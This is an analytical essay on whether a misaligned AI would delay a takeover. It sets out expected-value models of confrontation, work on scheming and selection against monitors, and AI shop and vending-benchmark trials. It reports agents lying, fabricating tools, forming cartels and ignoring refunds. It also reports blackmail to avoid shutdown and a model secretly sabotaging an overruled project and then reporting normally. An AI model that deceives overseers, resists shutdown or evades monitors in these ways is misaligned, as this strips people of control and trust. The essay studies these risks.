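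Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, isolates what an AI loses by delaying. In his model, an AI earns a reward r at each step, faces a chance q that people shut it down, and values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before. Cooperating forever is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − q)). Confronting people always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown but carries a penalty C, so it is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and q = 1%, cooperation is worth about 50r and confrontation 99r − C, so the AI confronts people if C is less than about 49r. If γ is 0.9, the figures are 9.2r and 9r − C. The AI then cooperates even if C is zero, because taking over uses up one step's reward and it values later rewards too little to make up for that.

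In this model a takeover always succeeds and conditions never change, so an AI that would ever confront people does so immediately. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of success grows. So a planner waits only if it cares enough about the future to want a takeover and feels safe enough in the present to put it off.

A planner could sabotage safety work while it waits. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI that knows it is too weak to take over and mostly does what people ask, but quietly sabotages safety research where the results are hard to check. It never attempts a takeover, but a later model takes over. Such sabotage might raise p(later), but each act also gives people another chance to notice.

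### What retraining, replacement and rivals do to the odds

If an AI has a 50% chance of keeping its aim through each year, its chance of surviving unchanged, s, is 12.5% after three years and 6.25% after four. If it has a 5% chance of success now and a 50% chance later, it would wait three years but not four.

Retraining could change the planner's aim itself. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether behaving well in training would let an AI keep its goals unchanged. He thinks it is at least not obvious that this "goal-guarding" would work, because the AI would have to spend its training acting as though it had other goals, and this might change the goals it is trying to protect.

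A planner that waits may also be replaced by a model that doesn't share its goal. In one of Carlsmith's examples, GPT-6 has a strange goal and no chance of escape, while GPT-8 will be able to escape. Even if good behaviour preserves the goal throughout GPT-6's own training, GPT-8 will not automatically share it. GPT-6 would have to influence the training of GPT-7, which would then have to influence the training of GPT-8, both without developers noticing. If each handover has a 40% chance of success, s is 16% and GPT-6 should wait. If each has a 30% chance, s is 9% and GPT-6 should act, if it has any way to do so.

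Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, considers three ways in which an early AI's aims might carry over, and doubts all of them:

- Successors might have similar goals by default. But many different goals are consistent with good performance, and developers can deliberately change the training data between models.
- A successor might reward the earlier AI for its help. But the two cannot agree on terms in advance.
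- The earlier AI might train its successor to share its goals. But it would have to do so in secret, when its own developers had failed to align it while working openly.

A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* thought the answer depends on the AI's aim. An AI that wants to conquer the universe in order to answer queries correctly can expect the next model to want something similar, since developers train both to answer queries. An AI that wants all chimpanzees to have six fingers on their right hand probably can't expect that. This fits Bostrom's point that an AI may not care about its own survival if it expects a successor to share its goals. The value of s depends on how long the aim lasts, so an AI that expects to run for only six months might still be very patient.

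Rival AIs reduce the value of waiting because one of them might take over first, which lowers s, and because they might share in the gains. Carlsmith imagines an AI at a second-tier company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years, with many AIs competing for power afterwards. If it expects to get only a fifth of the prize, and values the prize in proportion to its share, waiting with an s of 20% is worth 2% instead of 10%. It should then act now on its 5% chance, if acting alone would win it the whole prize.

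People can also lower s by being quick to shut down AIs they distrust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects people to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Frequent retraining and replacement could similarly lead AIs to make attempts earlier, when they are weaker. This helps if early attempts are mostly harmless, but it is a serious danger if a weak AI can still do enormous damage.

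The rule leaves out a third option, bargaining. Redwood Research suggests that companies could pay an early misaligned AI, through a foundation that represents its interests, to reveal its misalignment and help with safety work. An AI with a 5% chance of getting everything it wants should prefer a promise of 10% of that if it thinks people are 60% likely to keep the promise, because the promise is then worth 6%. Redwood Research considers the credibility of human promises the main bottleneck.

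### Punishing early attempts

A failed attempt to seize control might teach an AI to wait longer. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. Alex understands its training well, and Magma takes only basic safety measures. If Alex tried to seize control too early and people stopped it, Magma's obvious response would be to give the attempt a large negative reward. Magma would also search past records for similar behaviour and train Alex on artificial situations that might tempt it again.

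Cotra expects punishing warning signs to greatly reduce the misbehaviour Magma can detect. But Magma can only punish attempts that fail, so its penalties fit "never seize control" and "seize control only when you will win" equally well. Alex would still get the most reward from a swift coup that ended Magma's ability to change its rewards. She therefore thinks the punishment is likely to make Alex "more patient and calculating" and further warning signs harder to see.

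Imagine a cruder process in which a company repeatedly tests 300 candidate models and discards any that it catches misbehaving. A hundred of them never misbehave. Another hundred misbehave at every opportunity, and each test has a 90% chance of catching each of them. The last hundred misbehave only when they are unlikely to be noticed, and each test has a 5% chance of catching each of them. The first test catches about 95 models. After ten tests, the company has the hundred honest models, about 60 careful ones and practically none of the reckless ones. The next test catches only about three. The share of untrustworthy models has fallen from 67% to 37%, but the number caught per test has fallen by 97%, so a company that judged its progress by that number would be far too confident.

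Training modifies a model instead of discarding it, so a more hopeful outcome is possible. Carlsmith notes that an AI which expects escape to fail might pursue its goal openly early in training. The penalties might then change its goals and turn it into something other than a schemer, although he adds that they could also push it towards scheming. Cotra's argument is strongest for an AI that already understands why it is being penalised. Punishing bad behaviour before an AI understands this may do much more good.

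Her argument also assumes that Magma keeps racing ahead, and she is not confident in her conclusion even then. A company could instead study the failed attempt, stop using the model, or train on its internal computations as well as its actions. The last option isn't safe by default either, since a model might learn to hide its intentions in its computations too.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a similar kind of selection among AIs already in use. Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned variants give some of theirs to people. Misaligned variants spread if their expected loss to monitors (the chance of detection times the share of resources confiscated) is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. If aligned variants give away 10%, monitors that catch 30% of misaligned variants and confiscate half of their resources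 prevent this, because the expected loss is 15%. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection weakens as misalignment spreads. In this example, once more than a third of the population is misaligned, detection falls below 20%, the expected loss falls below 10%, and misaligned variants take over.

### What a patient planner needs

The objection assumes that the AI knows it has gaps. An AI that knows it has no payment account can look for one, but an AI that confidently remembers a false account number has no reason to check it. The AI can also misjudge its chances of success, and it applies the waiting rule to its own estimates. Suppose its chance is 5% now and 50% later, and s is 60%. Waiting is worth 30%, so it should wait. If it overestimates its current chance as 40%, it will attack. Experiments on self-knowledge test whether models make this kind of mistake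 on ordinary tasks.

The AI must also care about the distant future. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year has no reason to scheme for an escape. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip may prefer to make a dozen now, while one that wants as many as possible might wait for a tiny chance of making 10⁷⁰. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that people will at first notice misbehaviour by AIs that care mainly about reward or success on the current task. It warns, however, that this misbehaviour may never look incriminating enough to make anybody much more cautious.

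Finally, the AI must act consistently across copies. Companies run many copies of a model at once, each with a different context, and the copies choose their words partly at random, so even copies with the same aim may not all wait. Copies that care only about their current task have little reason to hold back for the sake of the others. A single reckless copy could expose the plan the others were following, unless people mistook its behaviour for another blunder.

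## Observations of helpful agents running real shops

How much we can learn about a hostile agent from a helpful agent's blunder depends on what caused the blunder. An agent trying to steal could be as ignorant as the shop agent in Anthropic's office, but it would probably not be as generous. Anthropic and Andon Labs have published enough about their trials to sort the main blunders roughly by cause.

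### The trials

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs had tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and wanted to try the same thing with real customers. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that a machine in a public place would probably have been vandalized, so the company asked Anthropic, an existing client, for space. The Decoder reproduced a chart of the shop's finances that runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

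Anthropic told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had an email tool, which it believed could reach wholesalers. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost about a fifth of its starting money, and the steepest fall came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid.

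Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* that any adult could run a simple vending business. By that standard, the agent's mistakes were blunders.

For phase two, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, a tool for creating payment links and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first, and a third to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

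In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested both versions over three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025; republished by To Vima), by the reporter who stocked the machine, describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to get things for free. The first version was more than $1,000 in debt when the second replaced it about a week into the trial. The second resisted for a while, then also gave everything away.

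### Five blunders and their causes

The agent invented its payment account because it didn't know the real account details and failed to check. An agent trying to steal would have had more reason to check, but none of the tools Anthropic listed for phase one would have shown it incoming payments, and none would obviously have let it open its own account. In phase two, the agent could send customers a payment link, so it presumably no longer had to supply account details from memory.

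The agent sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without looking up the cost, which it could have done by searching the web. Anthropic thought the agent's enthusiasm for customers' requests played a part. But eagerness to please doesn't explain every bad decision. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind, even though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit.

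Critics can take the Irn-Bru case as a sign that the agent wasn't trying hard, since anyone who wanted money would have looked up the price. Optimists can reply that Anthropic had explicitly told the agent to make a profit, and it still didn't act like a merchant. An agent with its own aim would avoid the blunder only if that aim guided its behaviour much more firmly than the instruction did.

The discounts are the clearest case of eagerness to please. Customers talked the agent into them on Slack, and other customers then used them to bargain down prices it had already quoted. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

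Other models behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by six models, none of which made a meaningful profit. All the agents were sycophantic, and some gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. One agent launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. By its own estimate, it had taken orders for goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice only after someone questioned whether this was financially viable, and it then cancelled the orders.

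A selfish agent would have no reason to give such discounts out of kindness. It might give some to be liked and so attract less suspicion, but it would then choose whom to favour and track the cost. The relapse is more relevant to a hostile agent. If the first agent went back to discounts because it had forgotten its decision, a hostile agent could forget a decision too.

The claim to have a body is harder to explain. Anthropic had told the agent that it was digital and that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work. On 31 March, it reported discussing restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and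 a red tie. When staff told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

The agent then made up another event, a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. It recorded the meeting in its notes, gave this explanation to staff and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

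The agent's instructions contained the relevant fact, but the agent didn't apply it to itself. This is the failure of "self-locating" knowledge that *Taken out of context* describes. Neither kindness nor laziness explains the error, and correction didn't immediately help, so as far as anyone can tell, an agent with a hostile aim would be about as likely to make it. Such an agent might promise to meet an accomplice in person, or plan around a meeting that its notes recorded but that never happened. Of the five blunders, this one best supports the optimists, though the evidence comes from one model during one night and morning.

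The agent gave goods away for several reasons. In Anthropic's office, it mostly gave in to requests. In the newsroom, the investigations reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading the first version that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a two-hour giveaway, which Futurism's *King Claudius* says it advertised as "pure supply and demand without price signals". Another journalist told it to stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, then gave both away.

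The second version had a supervisor, and at first it refused to cut prices. Long then produced a forged document that gave the business's purpose as the "fun, joy and excitement" of the newspaper's employees, along with minutes in which a board suspended the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. The shop agent passed these to the supervisor, which accepted them after some discussion. Here the main causes were a false belief about who was in charge and a failure to check it. A message to Andon Labs, which had set up the trial, would probably have corrected the belief.

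A hostile agent would not give away stock to be nice, but it could be just as gullible as a helpful one. That would be a serious weakness in a conspiracy, because an investigator could pose as an accomplice or forge a message from one. Obeying a doubtful order from a board doesn't show whether an agent is hostile, though. A planner that was biding its time might also obey, since it would not care about giving away snacks and a refusal might draw attention.

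### Which errors shrank

After the supervising agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. These figures overstate how strict the supervisor was, because it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the supervisor, and that the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first, much as 50 copies add little independent judgement to the selection argument.

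Procedures worked better. Anthropic prompted the agent to look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times that were more realistic. This and the inventory system, which showed what each item had cost, largely stopped the agent from selling at a loss. Anthropic found that clearer prompts also reduced unwise discounts, without training a model specially for shopkeeping.

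This is good evidence for the optimists' second step, that the gaps come from how developers build agents rather than from what the agents want. When developers added a missing tool or a required check, errors shrank even though the agent's goal stayed the same. But it also weakens the third step, that an early misaligned AI will have the same gaps. The fixes took only months, used ordinary software and helped the business, so developers would probably apply them to any agent they sold.

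The third step still partly holds, because people designed the new tools and procedures after studying how the agent had failed. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that models are still very bad at working out which tools they need for a task, although they expect this to change. A shop agent doesn't have to work this out, because its operators want it to succeed. A planner with a secret aim can't ask its operators for a tool that would help it deceive them, so it would have to notice that it needed the tool and build it itself. It could still use the tools they had given it for its job, such as a customer database to keep track of accomplices.

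Eagerness to please fits the second step less neatly. If Anthropic is right to blame the models' training, the eagerness does come from how developers build agents. But it is also the closest thing these agents have to a want of their own, so here we can't separate how an agent is built from what it wants. A misaligned planner would presumably have gone through similar training. If it kept the habit of accommodating whoever was talking to it, a persistent journalist might talk it out of its plan. If its own aim had replaced the habit, we can learn little about it from the newsroom's tricks. No shop trial has tested either kind of agent.

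The shop agent in Anthropic's own office was still credulous in phase two. A staff member claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for his preferred name for the supervising agent, the shop's chief executive, and the shop agent believed him. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. When someone reported shoplifting, it proposed messaging the thieves, whom nobody had identified, and offered the person who reported it $10 an hour to act as a security officer. That is well below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

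The best-known example from this phase is less damning because it involved a law that few competent shopkeepers would have known. An engineer suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

### Bigger shops, newer models

Andon Labs later gave agents larger businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) identified the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, designed the shop and hired the staff, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to persuade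 an employee to come in at the last minute.

In August 2026, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written a staff policy and then forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it of the rules. Such forgetting would probably affect a hostile agent as well, and if that agent forgot what it had told an accomplice, only the accomplice could remind it.

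Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to a passage from Andon Labs in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona presumably knew plenty about eggs but had not connected that knowledge to the kitchen it was running. An agent planning to use a laboratory or a power station could make similar but more serious mistakes.

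The simplest business has improved the most. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better than the current vending agent. He has a company to promote, but it is plausible that, as he explains, agents do best when the operation is simple and they have one task at a time. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of the company's agents with many requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

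The same agent turned down a request that came with a forged letter on hotel notepaper, whereas a forged document had ended all sales in the newsroom. This apparent improvement may be due more to the models' training against harmful requests than to any new skill at spotting forgeries. The journalists had been asking for things such as firearms and marijuana, and the first shop agent had also refused sensitive orders in 2025.

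Profit is an unreliable measure of progress in the larger shops. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported in September that Luna's shop had no customers and was losing money fast. But its founders had never expected it to make much money, and a person might also struggle to cover that rent by selling candles and tote bags. Mistakes such as forgotten shifts and uncookable eggs are better evidence of what the agents know than profit is.

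### Limits of the shop trials

The trials involve very few runs. Suppose an episode like the one with the blazer has a 10% chance of happening on each machine each month. Twelve machines would then run for a month without one 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Anthropic describes no repeat in phase two, which is encouraging, but a few months at a handful of locations is too little to show whether the problem was fixed or just didn't happen to recur.

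The trials also had no comparison group. No human shopkeeper ran the same refrigerator for the same customers, and nobody ran the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old ones. Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout, so it can't say how much each change contributed. Its staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing for deals by phase two, which would have reduced the discounts even if the agent had learned nothing. The newsroom trial comes closest to a direct comparison because the same people tested both versions, but they had a week's practice before testing the second. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have broken down there because its context window had filled up. Anthropic also noted that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers the public.

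Many customers tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each machine. Andon Labs accepts that this makes the deployments less realistic in return for free safety testing. Ordinary shoppers would probably have caused fewer blunders. But a hostile agent would face investigators, so its situation might resemble the newsroom more than a normal shop.

The operators also caused some of the gaps. They told the first agent that it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. For a while, Andon Labs showed its agents only the display names of Slack users, so the agents could not easily tell an employee from an impostor. Customers exploited this by copying an employee's profile and persuading an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve purchases.

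The agents also had little reason to hide mistakes. They announced their giveaways to everyone and recorded their errors in notes that their operators could read. Andon Labs found lies, but it describes nearly all of them as made up to please a customer. An agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team. When Petersson asked for the members' names, the agent reasoned that it didn't have any, then gave him four made-up names.

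Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. Backlund questioned it five times, told it he didn't believe the tool existed and finally warned that he might replace its model or shut the system down. The agent gave the tool a name and a list of inputs, and at the end it offered to stop using the tool, but it never admitted to making the tool up. Backlund caught the lie because he knew which tools the agent had. Andon Labs' automated monitors might well have missed it, because they read only short stretches of conversation and often can't check whether a claim is true.

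## Simulations in which the agent is given something to win

Critics suspect that the shop agents blundered partly because they had no strong reason not to. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a version of this suspicion in a simulated business. The agent knows that only its final bank balance counts, and it faces several kinds of trouble that Andon Labs' real machines had run into.

### A year with one vending machine

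The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. A full year produces 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than a context window can hold, so the agent has tools for notes and reminders.

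Some suppliers try to exploit the agent with outrageous prices or a bait and switch, and even honest ones haggle. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent's instructions make its year-end balance the only measure of success. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter order, to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

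Andon Labs usually averages five runs per model but used six for the newest ones. In a second version, the Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival machines at the same location. They can write to each other and trade, but each has its own score.

### What the models earned

Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478 until February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. Opus 4.7 then raised the record to $10,937. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, did worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 narrowly took the record over the summer, and in September two OpenAI models beat it. The table combines the balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and adds what the company reported about each model's conduct.

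| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, took part in price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
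| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | False refund promise, invented quotes, price cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused cartels |

Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5 alone.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model makes about a quarter of that. Nobody appears to have tested the estimate by having people play the full year. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds that they rise by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, although progress in AI has often not followed a straight line.

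The best agents told to win are well short of a good human player, but unlike the first office agent, they make money. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling persistently or switching suppliers.

### Lies and broken promises

Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

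Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires reading the whole context and the reasoning. A supplier who found out that the $1.00 was false could not tell whether it was a lie or a blunder.

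Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. Opus 5 mostly ignored refund requests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it refunded a total of $8.54 over six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, since the agents could report problems to management but only ever got the same automatic reply. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid refunds.

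In the arena, Opus 5 also broke eleven truces with rival agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and told it nothing for a week, during which both rivals undercut it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 had steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

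These lies took some knowledge of the situation. Opus 5.5 had to infer that the new supplier couldn't see the old one's prices, and Opus 5 had to infer that Kimi K3 would keep relying on the agreement. But most of the lies needed only one email, and the agent never had to keep them up. A real wholesaler could have asked for an invoice. titotal's doubts concern plans that deceive many people for years, and a false quote for soda is fairly harmless by comparison.

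The operators could also find the lies easily, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Grok 4.7 even recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This fits the argument, drawn from Goertzel, that a long deception needs records which overseers can read. But the suppliers who accepted a false quote couldn't read the agents' notes, so they couldn't detect the lie that way.

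### Blunders that remained

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed much worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the model, though it still took part in price-fixing. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on an overpriced "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. When its Coke was too expensive to sell in the arena, it refused to lower the price and wrote about "premium positioning".

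Opus 4.8 kept disorganised notes. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping files, including one called biz_state and another called BUSINESS_STATE. Andon Labs suspects that the model was thinking too much. It did much better with its reasoning setting on "High" than on "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. On "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner, so it had to summarise and discard its history more than twice as often.

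Reasoning effort isn't the same as wanting to win, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that a planner could remove its blunders by trying harder. A planner that thinks through every step of its plot would also fill its context window. It could reduce the problem by taking better notes, as later models seem to do. A full context window doesn't explain every weak score, though, since Fable 5 stayed well below Opus 4.7 at every setting.

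Older models were gullible in simpler ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before receiving any details of the order, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6 each, Futurism reports. It had been told to maximise its balance, so it had good reason to compare prices first.

### What "whatever it takes" permits

How much the lies reveal about the models depends on whether their instructions allowed lying. According to a story on Radio Royal's website, Opus 4.6 simply followed its instructions, because Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it takes. On this reading, the agent was still a cooperative assistant that served its operator at the expense of suppliers and customers. Bluffing is also common in business negotiations, and people lie freely in games where everyone knows that lying is part of the play.

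But GPT-6 Astra had the same goal, never lied, and came first. An employer who tells a salesperson to do whatever it takes to meet a target doesn't normally mean fraud, and most salespeople know that. At least one model clearly knew it too. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then in the same run considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An agent that treats an act as forbidden and does it anyway comes close to overreach.

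In Andon Labs's other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and the company speculates that the model avoids easily detected acts more than seriously harmful ones.

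Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it usually seemed to fear a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI that behaves well only while misbehaving looks risky. A few lines of reasoning about soda prices are weak evidence of this trait, but they are at least the right kind of evidence to look for.

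The models' awareness of the simulation makes these results harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishment the designers had programmed. A model could be less honest than it would be in a real shop because nobody real will lose money, or more careful because it suspects a test. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has established whether models distinguish a benchmark from reality as reliably as people distinguish a video game from reality. TechFeed also notes that five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Anthropic used its own audits, so both findings may be correct for their own settings.

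This awareness poses a different problem for the optimists, because it weakens the first step of their argument, that models misunderstand their situation. The office agent believed that it could wear a blazer, but by 2026 models often recognised that they were in a simulation. The Cambridge AI ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News, as Futurism reports, that models had gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

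### One model, one shop, two sets of orders

Comparing the newsroom agent that gave away a PlayStation with the Opus 4.6 agent that formed a cartel doesn't show that an agent stops blundering once it has something to win. The two agents ran on different models and had different tools. The newsroom's customers were journalists trying to trick the agent, whereas simulated customers only buy snacks and complain. The agents' orders also differed less than the contrast suggests, because Anthropic had told its first shop agent to make a profit too.

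Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative because the goal stays the same while the model changes. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, less than it started with, and Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. Something other than motive must explain the difference, so a strong incentive is not enough to remove blunders. An incentive may still make a difference, but nobody has published a run without one for comparison.

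A test that isolates motive would keep the model, shop, suppliers, tools, weather and customer complaints the same and change only the agent's instructions. Testers would tell the agent to serve customers well and stay in business in half of the runs, and that only the final balance counts in the other half. They would then count blunders by cause instead of comparing profits, since an agent could earn more simply by refusing more refunds.

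If critics are right that the agents weren't trying, the ruthless agent should check prices and payments that the ordinary agent leaves unchecked. It should still make about as many mistakes as the ordinary agent when it can't get the fact it needs or when its memory fails. Optimists would expect both agents to blunder in much the same way, except that the ruthless one would give fewer gifts to customers. Either result would be easy to recognise, and a mixed result would show which blunders to expect even from a motivated agent.

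Comparing the two agents reliably can take dozens of runs. If the ordinary agent paid a fake supplier in half of its runs and the ruthless agent did so in a fifth, testers would need about 39 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With only five or six, they would often miss it. At the prices Andon Labs gives, 78 runs would cost about $8,100 with GPT-6 Sol ($104 each) and about $63,000 with GPT-6 Astra ($810 each). A large developer could afford either.

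The test could also be repeated with human customers who try to trick the agent without knowing which instructions it has. This would restore the pressure that made the newsroom agent fail. Neither version would create a misaligned planner, though, because an agent that pursues money at its operators' request has nothing to hide from them. The test can therefore measure the effect of effort but not of concealment.

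### Aims that conflict with the orders

Experiments on concealment give the model a reason to act against its operators. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that, in fictional scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and some took harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder. Blackmail reveals the scheme to the victim at once, but under the waiting rule a model about to be shut down should still act, because its chance of surviving until later is near zero and even a small chance of success now is worth taking. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a model with more time would be patient.

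In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with newer models. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one new scenario, which they ran 20 times with each of 12 models, a model works for an AI company on a research project it has objected to, and its managers have overruled it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of its 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one case, it reasoned that open resistance would fail because the team would restart the work, so it quietly altered the work that night and reported a normal result. It admitted this when the project lead asked several direct questions. The researchers conclude that without those questions, the team would have gone ahead unaware of the change.

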